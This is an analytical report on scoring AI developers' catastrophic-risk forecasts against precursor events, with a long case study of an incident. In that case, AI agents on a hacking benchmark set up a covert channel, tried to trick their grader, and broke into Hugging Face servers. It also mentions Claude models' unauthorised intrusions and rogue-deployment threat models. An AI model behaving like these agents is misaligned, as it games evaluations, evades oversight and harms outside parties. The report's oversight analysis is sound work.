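# Scoring AI developers' catastrophic risk forecasts against precursor events

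## What developers say about catastrophic risk and the case for scoring earlier events

A catastrophe forecast is an AI developer's stated probability that its AI will contribute to a defined catastrophic outcome within a defined period. Such outcomes include a pandemic that someone engineers with a model's help, or a model sabotaging the organisation that runs it. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, know more than outsiders about what those models can do and how well their safeguards work. Governments, investors and the public have good reason to want both the companies' estimates and a way to check them.

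Precursor scoring is one possible check. Alongside the catastrophe forecast, a developer would forecast earlier and more frequent events, such as a model reaching a capability level that the developer has defined in advance as dangerous, a serious incident, an attempt at misuse, or a near miss in which the last remaining safeguard held. Somebody would later record which of these events happened and score the forecasts, in the hope that the scores help people judge the catastrophe forecast, which nobody can score directly.

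### What developers publish now

Developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, publishes a regular series of risk assessments. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated four dangers. It used "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage by the company's own models and help for small groups seeking known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the danger from AI that automates research "very low", and help for better-funded groups seeking novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (models acting against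 their developer's intentions) as very low but higher than for earlier models.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, raised the company's misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the reasoning that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's argument arrived at "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. The change therefore reflects a loss of confidence at least as much as a higher estimate, and readers cannot separate the two or tell whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold. The formula behind the rating does not resolve this, because Anthropic argues for its terms in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

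Some passages do include numbers. For sabotage, the February report prioritizes scenarios that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but that figure describes how bad a scenario would be, not how probable it is.

Outside reviewers have examined these ratings with varying access to company data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes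 (2026) worked from the company's report alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Such reviews are valuable for testing whether the evidence supports a rating, but they cannot yet show whether a "very low" rating turned out to be wrong.

Other developers mostly offer less. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine companies and found that five publish safety frameworks, with thresholds that are rarely quantitative. Independent assessors use similarly imprecise language. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents there "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without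 human knowledge or permission. METR added that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", an alarming forecast with no number and no date. The language for investors is looser still. In Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic calls it possible that its models will develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which is compatible with any probability above zero.

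### Why nobody can mark a rating of "low"

A forecast here is a probability attached to a definite event, such as a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow. Scoring it requires a resolution, which is a decision, under a stated rule and by a stated date, about whether the event happened. Two friends betting on whether a train will be late, for example, might agree that "late" means more than five minutes behind the timetable, according to the arrivals board. The resolver is the person or body that makes the decision.

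Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a garage tells a hundred customers that there is a 90% chance their car will be ready by five, and about ninety of the cars are, the garage is well calibrated. Nobody could establish that from one customer. Tail risk is the probability of the rarest and most severe outcomes, such as a fire that destroys a house.

A rating of "low" doesn't meet this standard because it has no number to compare with a frequency and no closing date. The event isn't sharply defined either, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately adopts no statutory definition.

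Suppose a developer fixed all of this and forecast a 1% chance of a precisely defined catastrophe in each year. If that figure is correct and the years are independent, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the true figure is 0.1%, the probability is about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1, although the two figures differ tenfold. The developer will also have replaced its models many times by then, so the ten-year record would cover different systems.

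A single catastrophe would not refute a developer's forecast of a 1% risk, because events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. There may also be nobody left to hold the developer accountable, and if there is, a fine or a damaged reputation will hardly matter to a company after such a disaster. A developer that understates the risk therefore faces no meaningful penalty whether or not the catastrophe happens.

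### Abaluck's proposal

In June 2026 the economist Jason Abaluck proposed a scheme that uses more frequent events to avoid part of this difficulty. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) proposes that a government agency or an outside body build a suite of forecasting models, called "evaluators", on top of frontier models of different origins. The evaluators would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific dangerous events if the laboratory continues as planned, for example over the next one, three, six and twelve months. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only their probabilities, together with explanatory records for the regulator.

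If those probabilities rise above a certain level, the regulator pauses further development. It lifts the pause once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the trigger levels for separate analysis, but says that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action. The case for acting on forecasts is that many existing rules respond to capabilities a model has already shown, and by then the dangerous transition may have taken place.

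He requires every forecast to specify five things: the condition under which it applies, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people it covers, and the causal role the model must have played. In his worked example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 with general access before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, by 1 June 2029. Access to GPT-7 must have been a substantial contributing factor, or one without which the incident would not have happened. Two honest people could usually agree on whether this forecast had come true, but only after the disaster had happened or the deadline had passed.

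In the second half of the design, Abaluck therefore applies the same template to events that resolve more often: the release dates of models, the benchmark results of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, signs that a model can replicate itself without human help, and tests of how well a model persuades people to do things. He argues that these resolve often enough to show whether the evaluators are calibrated and whether inside access makes them more accurate than forecasters without it. He also wants a comparison with human forecasters before anyone relies on the system. By his analysis, the best language models in mid-2026 were about as accurate as the median forecast from the public but less accurate than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. He considers success on intermediate events one of the things to establish before concluding that models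 can forecast catastrophe, though it is harder to say whether that success would be enough.

### What changes when the developer forecasts

Abaluck's scheme uses forecasters other than the developers. He believes laboratories have too little incentive to reduce existential risk because they would not bear all the harm a disaster would cause. He thinks they could pilot his scheme, but that external regulation is ultimately necessary. Precursor scoring for developers keeps his validation events but makes the developers the forecasters.

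Scoring forecasts of precursor events instead of catastrophes has practical advantages. Developers already have access to their own code and know their own plans, and they don't have to disclose trade secrets. Regulators have also taken a first step, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk.

But the developer has a stake in its own forecast. Announcing a 5% chance of disaster would give regulators a reason to stop it and investors a reason to leave. An uncorrupted outside evaluator gains nothing from a reassuring forecast, so its scores mainly measure skill. A developer's scores also depend on its candour, and a poor score won't show whether it lacked skill or candour.

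The developer also controls some of the outcomes, such as release dates, the first item on Abaluck's list. Predicting when a company will release its next model is a fair test of how much inside access helps an outside evaluator. But the company itself can score perfectly by keeping to its own schedule, and that score wouldn't measure its judgement of risk.

The count of precursor events can also depend on how thoroughly the developer looks for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. That search had missed a set of transcripts, which yielded a fourth incident,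 dating from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A resolver counting such incidents would have recorded three at the end of July and four in September.

### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the case for scoring developers on precursors runs as follows.

1. Precursors resolve often and clearly.
2. A proper score on precursors rewards honesty, in that a developer expects its best mark when it reports the probability it actually believes.
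3. Skill or honesty on precursors tells us something about the catastrophe forecast.
4. Scoring does not spoil the precursors: they remain as good a sign of danger once marks depend on them as they were before.

If all four premises hold, a regulator can learn within a few years how far to trust a developer's forecast of catastrophic risk, which it could otherwise never check. The rest of the discussion tests them against theory, numerical examples, forecasting studies and the experience of other industries.

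Events short of catastrophe clearly occur, and there is already some evidence of how often. Besides the four intrusions, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its safeguards had lapsed, for eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But the disagreement over the early-warning threshold suggests that it can be hard to tell whether such an event has occurred. A scoring formula requires a yes or a no, and METR, despite extensive access to Anthropic's data, concluded only that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold.

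Frequent events, clear resolution and honest reporting would be useful even without the rest of the argument, because regulators would have a checkable record of the incidents and dangerous capabilities each developer expects and could plan around it. They would learn something new about catastrophe only if the third premise holds. That premise assumes both that a developer who judges common dangers well also judges the rarest ones well, and that a developer who is candid about common dangers stays candid about the rarest. Incentives work against the second assumption. A company might report its precursor forecasts honestly because they will be scored, but distort its catastrophe forecast because nobody can score it. Its good record on precursors would then make the distorted forecast seem more credible.

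Scoring developers on precursor events could make the records of those events less reliable. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts when no score depended on what it found. A developer whose score worsened with each unexpected incident could improve it by searching fewer transcripts, without making its models any safer.

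## What counts as a precursor and when it can be resolved

A precursor is an observable event, short of catastrophe, that people have reason to think makes catastrophe more likely or is a step towards it. The four kinds are threshold crossings, serious incidents, misuse attempts and near misses. They differ in how often they happen and who finds out first, and both differences affect whether anyone can score a forecast about them.

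### Threshold crossings, serious incidents and near misses

A threshold crossing is a finding that a model has reached one of the danger levels in its developer's safety policy. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the policies commonly include capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

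OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. On that record, a leading developer crosses perhaps one or two thresholds a year in each area of risk. The wording of a question matters a lot. "Will OpenAI designate a model Critical by the end of August?" would have resolved no because the designation came one day late, whereas "Will OpenAI be unable to rule out that a model is Critical by the end of August?" would have resolved yes about three weeks before the deadline.

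The developer runs the tests, so it sees a threshold crossing first, and it usually also decides whether the result counts. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders oversees the framework. Outsiders often lack the definitions needed to check such a decision. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that Anthropic had not published how it defined its thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports that developers differ substantially in how they apply and test thresholds, so a crossing at one company may not be equivalent to a crossing at another.

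Thresholds also change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise by G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches an existing one. Anyone who writes a question about crossing a threshold should therefore name the version of the policy that applies.

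A serious incident is an event involving an AI model that caused, or came close to causing, harm of a kind that a law or code requires developers to report. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed five such intrusions between July and September, counting the Hugging Face break-in as one. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, so how often they occur depends heavily on how severe an event must be to count. The victim may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did, which gives someone other than the developer a chance to establish what happened.

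A near miss is an event that would have caused serious harm had one or more remaining safeguards failed. Some near misses are also serious incidents, but many fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents began trying to replace a trusted software image on an internal server with one they controlled. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the substitution worked, and the company's systems could have run the false image automatically when they next started a container that used it. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Luck seems to have prevented the harm, so a resolver would have to decide whether luck counts as a safeguard, and how much damage the agents would have done given that they were trying to pass a hacking test.

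Nobody knows how common near misses are, because the first people to see them are the developer's own staff, who may not recognise them. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to agents using an internal server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began eleven days later. A record of near misses would have included the June episode only if someone had thought it worth including.

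### Why counts of misuse depend on the search

A misuse attempt is a person's effort to use a model to cause harm, whether or not it succeeds. Such attempts are by far the most frequent kind of precursor, and usually only the developer can see them. Developers publish threat reports about campaigns they disrupt and accounts they ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used the company's coding tool, a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. Anthropic presents these as recent examples, so they can't be used to estimate how many criminals were misusing models in these ways in 2025.

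An attempt at misuse appears in a published count only if the developer's systems detect it, an analyst classifies it as misuse and the company decides to report it. Suppose criminals run 1,000 campaigns on a developer's models in one year, and the developer detects 10% of them and reports 100. The next year they run 800 campaigns, but better detection catches 25%, and the developer reports 200. If the developer had correctly forecast that misuse would fall by a fifth, its forecast would look badly wrong when scored against the published count, which doubled.

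Detection changes quickly. For Astra, OpenAI gave its monitoring systems for high-risk users more context to help them catch more cyber abuse. It also set the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. Each change would alter a count of blocked requests even if every user behaved as before.

Some of the requests that developers block come from defenders. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July intrusion, they submitted the attacker's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). A resolver who counted blocked requests would have recorded the victim's investigation as misuse attempts and missed an attacker who made the same switch.

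There is no agreed list of precursors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

A better question would keep the search method the same throughout the forecast period. A developer could forecast what share of 100,000 randomly sampled conversations a particular detector will flag. The detector's version and settings would stay fixed, and an outside auditor would draw the sample. This would still miss whatever the detector cannot recognise, and it would handle rare, serious campaigns badly because few would appear in any sample. For those, it may be better to forecast cases that outsiders can confirm, such as criminal charges that name the model.

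### Causes, indicators and smaller harms

An event can be related to catastrophe in three ways that people often confuse. It can be a step on the causal path, an indicator that rises and falls with the risk, or a smaller version of the same harm. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen to the risk if the event were prevented.

Nuclear power engineers break each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor core into causal steps to estimate its probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI by tracing chains from a model's capabilities to harm in society. If catastrophe would come from a model attacking power grids on its own, the ability to break into well-defended systems is a necessary step.

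A benchmark score is only an indicator of that ability. Contamination, where a model has seen the test material in training, could raise its score without making it any more dangerous, and deleting the test would not make any model safer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too.

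The extortion operation in Anthropic's report resembles a catastrophic cyberattack on a smaller scale and may use some of the same tools, but its causes can be quite different. Someone who wants to destroy a country's infrastructure doesn't need victims who can still pay, as an extortionist does. Police could eliminate this kind of extortion and barely reduce the risk of the larger attack.

Abaluck's proposed validation events include steps towards a catastrophe, indicators of dangerous abilities, and smaller harms. A model's ability to speed up the training of other models is plausibly a step towards AI that improves itself. He cites Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos Preview model made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. Success at persuading people to buy a product is an indicator of a model's ability to manipulate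 them, and a biosecurity failure short of disaster is a smaller harm. Changes in a company's valuation after a release are at best a distant indicator. A resolver can score forecasts of all of these, but a good score on company valuations should reassure people much less about catastrophe than a good score on self-improvement.

### Writing a question that somebody can resolve

Phrases like "a serious AI cyber incident" appear in risk reports, but reasonable people could disagree about whether one had occurred. Abaluck's template, which the previous section applied to a biological disaster, can turn this phrase into an event that a developer could forecast.

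The definition of a precursor starts with the outcome and its severity. One test is whether an AI agent ran commands without the owner's permission on a production system, meaning one that an organisation uses for its real work. This test is clearer than financial loss, which victims can take months to estimate. An agent that ran commands on such a system would meet the test even if it did no lasting damage, but one that only found a leaked password would not.

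The scope should cover systems belonging to any organisation other than the developer, anywhere in the world. The question's writers should also state whether unreleased models and internal tests count. If these are excluded, the Hugging Face break-in would largely fall outside the question.

The question could specify the model's causal role by requiring that one of the developer's own models ran the commands in the attack, and that nobody had told it to attack that organisation. This would limit the question to models that exceed their instructions, and misuse by criminals would need a separate question.

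A forecast question needs a deadline for the event and a later deadline for evidence of it, because developers sometimes discover incidents long afterwards. A question that accepted no evidence after 15 July would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, even though the agents had finished it by 13 July.

The remaining component is the condition under which the forecast applies. A developer that stops testing its agents' hacking skills removes one source of such incidents, so the forecast might apply only if testing continues. It is safer to require at least one test during the forecast period than to require testing throughout it. OpenAI blocked the relevant test on 20 July, so a condition that the test run until December would have voided the forecast after the incident it was meant to cover.

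Abaluck's five components leave out two things that a scored forecast also needs: a named resolver and a rule for counting. With those added, the question might read:

> Suppose the developer tests its agents' hacking skills at least once between 1 July and 31 December 2026. During that period, will an agent running on one of its models, released or not, execute commands on another organisation's production system, anywhere in the world, without the owner's permission and without a person telling it to attack that organisation? A named outside panel with access to the developer's logs will decide on 30 June 2027. Intrusions that are coordinated, or that share tools or stolen passwords, count as one event.

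### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. This was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the targets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reconstructs what happened next. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board on an internal server that supplied software to the agents. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

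To trick the program that marked their work, the agents looked for clues about how it operated. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that gave them control of Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before the intrusion ended on 13 July.

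This was plainly a serious incident, but whether it also crossed a threshold depends on who decides. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes several specialists who thought the models met OpenAI's definition of Critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also saw room for dispute, since the definition requires flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents might not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about it. In September it called Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in, the first model it had designated Critical. A question that relied on OpenAI's designation would have resolved no in July, but one judged by a panel of these specialists might well have resolved yes.

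The break-in was not misuse, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it looked like misuse at first. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was involved and suggested that the attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one.

It could also count as a near miss for something much worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. This may be the most important way to classify it, but it is the hardest to score because the resolver and the forecaster would have to agree on what the worse event was and how close it came to happening.

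The number of events depends just as much on what investigators choose to count. They could count one campaign, two models, 700 agents, or the more than 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's log. They could also count victims, since the agents used an account at another storage service and broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. Early estimates put the number of attackers at one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A forecast that one or two agents would attack outside systems would have looked accurate in July but far too low by the end of August.

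Counting the campaign as one event is the most defensible choice because the agents did not act independently. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, using passwords and techniques that others had posted. Counting each of the 700 agents as a separate incident would also let one weekend outweigh everything else in a developer's record. It is less clear when the event began and ended. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, had taken control of the same internal server in late June, and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

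On 16 July, nobody could have said whose forecast the break-in resolved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. The two companies didn't find out until 20 July that they were looking at the same stolen passwords, and OpenAI announced its models' role the next day. Under the question above, OpenAI's forecast would then resolve yes.

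A forecast about a single model would be harder to resolve. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. One Sol agent copied an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, so a question about Sol alone resolves yes if running commands is enough. If the criterion is instead whether the break-in depended on Sol, the question probably resolves no, because the research model drove most of the attack.

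The investigation also suggests how independent a resolver can be. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and its team read about 1,300 agent transcripts with the help of AI agents that made mistakes. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not query the research model. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions with the risk in mind that companies would stop inviting outsiders in. They had enough access to establish that the break-in happened and roughly how. Their remit did not cover whether it was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents, which a resolver counting a developer's incidents over a year would need to know.

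The table rates the four kinds of precursor on the evidence so far, most of which comes from two developers in a single year.

| Kind of precursor | Frequency at a leading developer | Clarity | Independence of the resolver | Closeness to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossing | One or two a year in each field of danger | Fair if the question names a policy version and a designation; poor otherwise | Low: the developer runs the tests and usually decides | Moderate: often a necessary step, with many still to come |
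| Serious incident | A few a year, depending on the severity required | Good for whether it happened; poor for how many events it was | Moderate: victims can confirm it, but the developer holds the logs | Varies: usually a smaller harm, sometimes a step towards a larger one |
| Misuse attempt | Constant | Poor unless the search stays the same | Very low: usually only the developer can see it | Mostly distant |
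| Near miss | Unknown, probably more often than serious incidents | Poor: it depends on what would have happened otherwise | Low: the developer's staff must first recognise and record it | Potentially the closest, if little else stood in the way |

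## How a proper scoring rule treats a precursor forecast

After a resolver decides whether a precursor happened, a formula turns the developer's probability and the outcome into a score. The second premise of the case for precursor scoring is that the right formula rewards honesty. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score.

### Why an honest report gets the best expected score

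The most obvious scoring formula penalizes a developer by the gap between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This formula can reward a developer for misreporting what it believes. Suppose a developer believes there is a 30% chance that one of its agents will break into an outside system this year. If it reports a probability of r, its expected penalty is 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r. That is smallest when r is zero, so the developer does best by reporting no risk.

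The Brier score squares the gap. For a developer that believes q and reports r, the expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the loss the developer expects even from an honest report, because the event is uncertain. The developer's report affects only (r − q)², which is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. In the example, an honest report of 30% has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a report of zero.

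The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A developer that reported 30% scores ln 0.3, or about −1.2, if the break-in happens and ln 0.7, or about −0.36, if it doesn't. Reversing the sign gives a loss, for which lower is better, as with the Brier score. Waggoner (2017), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets*, shows that reporting r while believing q raises the expected log loss by

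q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

This quantity is the relative entropy of the belief with respect to the report, measured in nats. It is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. This follows because ln x is less than x − 1 for every positive x except 1, so whenever the report r differs from the belief q, the quantity is greater than (q − r) + ((1 − q) − (1 − r)), which equals zero.

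*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition, under which a rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The distinction matters because a rule that gives every forecast zero is proper but useless. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

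### Small probabilities and the choice of rule

Two strictly proper rules can differ greatly in how much they penalize a dishonest report. Suppose the developer believes there is a 1% chance that its agents will disable a hospital's network, but reports 0.1%. This worsens its expected Brier score by 0.009², or 0.000081. Reporting 20% when it believes 30% worsens the expected score by 0.01, over 120 times as much, even though a regulator would probably be more alarmed by the tenfold understatement. The log score penalizes the second misreport only twice as much as the first.

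| Belief | Report | Expected Brier cost | Expected log cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.028 |

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains the difference through the curvature of each score. For a small error, the expected penalty is about half the squared error multiplied by the curvature. The curvature at probability q is 2 for the Brier score, whatever the value of q, and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the log score. The log score therefore penalizes an error of a tenth of a percentage point about 21 times as much near 1% as near 30%, while the Brier score penalizes it equally at both.

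The Brier score can also favor a forecaster who rules out a rare event over one who overestimates its probability. If the true probability is q, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast above 2q, because zero is closer to q. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) works through the case of a 0.1% probability, which is comparable to estimates for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck the Italian city. At that probability, a seismologist who ruled the earthquake out would have a better expected Brier score than one who gave it 0.25%. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) uses nearly the same numbers to argue that meteorologists should stop using the score. Jewson admits that he is appealing to the intuition that the forecast of zero is worse, but this seems right for dangerous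 precursors, since a regulator that reads "zero" will not prepare. Giving rare events a hundred times the weight would not help, because zero would still beat every forecast above 2q.

A score based on likelihood, which ranks forecasts as the log score does, favours the non-zero forecast over a forecast of zero only in samples where the event has happened at least once. Until then, a forecaster who always says zero has a perfect log score. Jewson overstates the score's advantage when he says that it favours the non-zero forecast in every sample.

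The log score's main drawback is that its penalties have no upper limit. If a developer gives a 0.01% probability to an event that then happens, it loses 9.2 nats. If its loss on 19 other questions averaged 0.3 nats, that one answer would make up over 60% of its total. A technicality can also cause a very large loss. Anyone who was 99.9% sure that OpenAI would designate Astra Critical by the end of August would have lost 6.9 nats because the designation came a day late.

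Capping the loss makes the log score improper, so a developer can expect a better score by misreporting its belief. *AlphaBet* (2026), which concerns training language models to forecast, proves this for a scorer that treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Under that cap, a developer that believes the risk is below about 0.27% does best by reporting zero, because it gains a little if nothing happens and the cap limits its loss if something does. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes the same flaw in the FluSight Challenge, an influenza forecasting competition that cut off its log scores at −10.

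A better solution is to limit the reports themselves to probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. A developer that believes an event has a 2% chance still does best by reporting 2%, one that believes 0.01% reports 0.1%, and nobody can lose more than 6.9 nats on a question. The limit stops forecasts from distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives that distinction as the reason to choose the log score. This matters little for precursors, because an event with less than a 0.1% chance is too rare to be much use for checking anyone's record.

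On balance, a log score with limits on the reported probabilities suits rare and severe precursors, while the Brier score is adequate for events with mid-range probabilities. Serafini and colleagues also favour the log score where an overconfident forecast could lead to deaths. The choice matters even more if developers train models to make the forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used five strictly proper rules as training rewards, and the resulting models forecast differently even though all five rules reward honest forecasts.

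### Bonuses, league tables and cautious forecasters

A regulator that adopts a proper score can undo its effect by attaching the wrong reward. MacKay points out that a bonus must be proportional to the score, because a non-linear function of a proper score is generally improper. Suppose a developer avoids an inspection if its Brier score on a question is below 0.1, and it believes the event has a 60% chance. An honest report of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the developer is inspected either way. A report of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens, which gives the developer, by its own estimate, a 60% chance of avoiding inspection.

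Prizes for first place cause a similar problem. MacKay describes leading a World Cup forecasting tournament in his university department with a few games to go. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Forecasters in second or third place have the opposite incentive and take risks. If all forecasts are due before the first event resolves, forecasters can't adjust to the standings, but a winner-takes-all prize still rewards gambling.

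Scoring developers against one another can also go wrong when there is no prize. Seismologists have ranked earthquake models with a "parimutuel gambling score", in which each model's gain depends on the other models' forecasts. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more competitors. With two, it is sound for comparing them directly, but not for ranking several models by scoring each against a common opponent. If the true probability is 0.1% and the opponent always forecasts 0.4%, a forecast of zero has the best expected score. A regulator that scored every developer against an industry average could have the same problem.

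Properness also assumes that the forecaster is neutral about risk. A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so a company that dislikes uncertain penalties has a reason to move its forecasts towards 50%. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known correction, which adjusts the payments so that the forecaster's satisfaction with the money, rather than the amount, follows a proper score. To use it, the regulator would need to know how much the company dislikes risk.

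### Scoring a yearly count of incidents

Many useful precursor forecasts have more than two possible outcomes. For the number of serious incidents in a year, a developer should assign a probability to each possible count. The log score uses only the probability assigned to the count that occurred. The ranked probability score, which *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) describes as an extension of the Brier score, adds up the Brier scores for "no incidents", "at most one", "at most two" and so on. Both scores are proper, and *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) presents both for counts of earthquakes.

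Unlike the log score, the ranked probability score gives a forecaster credit for being close. Suppose four incidents occur. One developer had given 10% to four and 90% to three, while another had given 10% to four and 90% to none. Both have a log loss of 2.3 nats, but the ranked probability score is 0.81 for the first developer and 3.24 for the second. The ranked probability score also stays finite when a forecast gives no probability to the actual count. A forecast can easily have this gap if the developer simulates a thousand possible years and none of them contains as many incidents as the real one.

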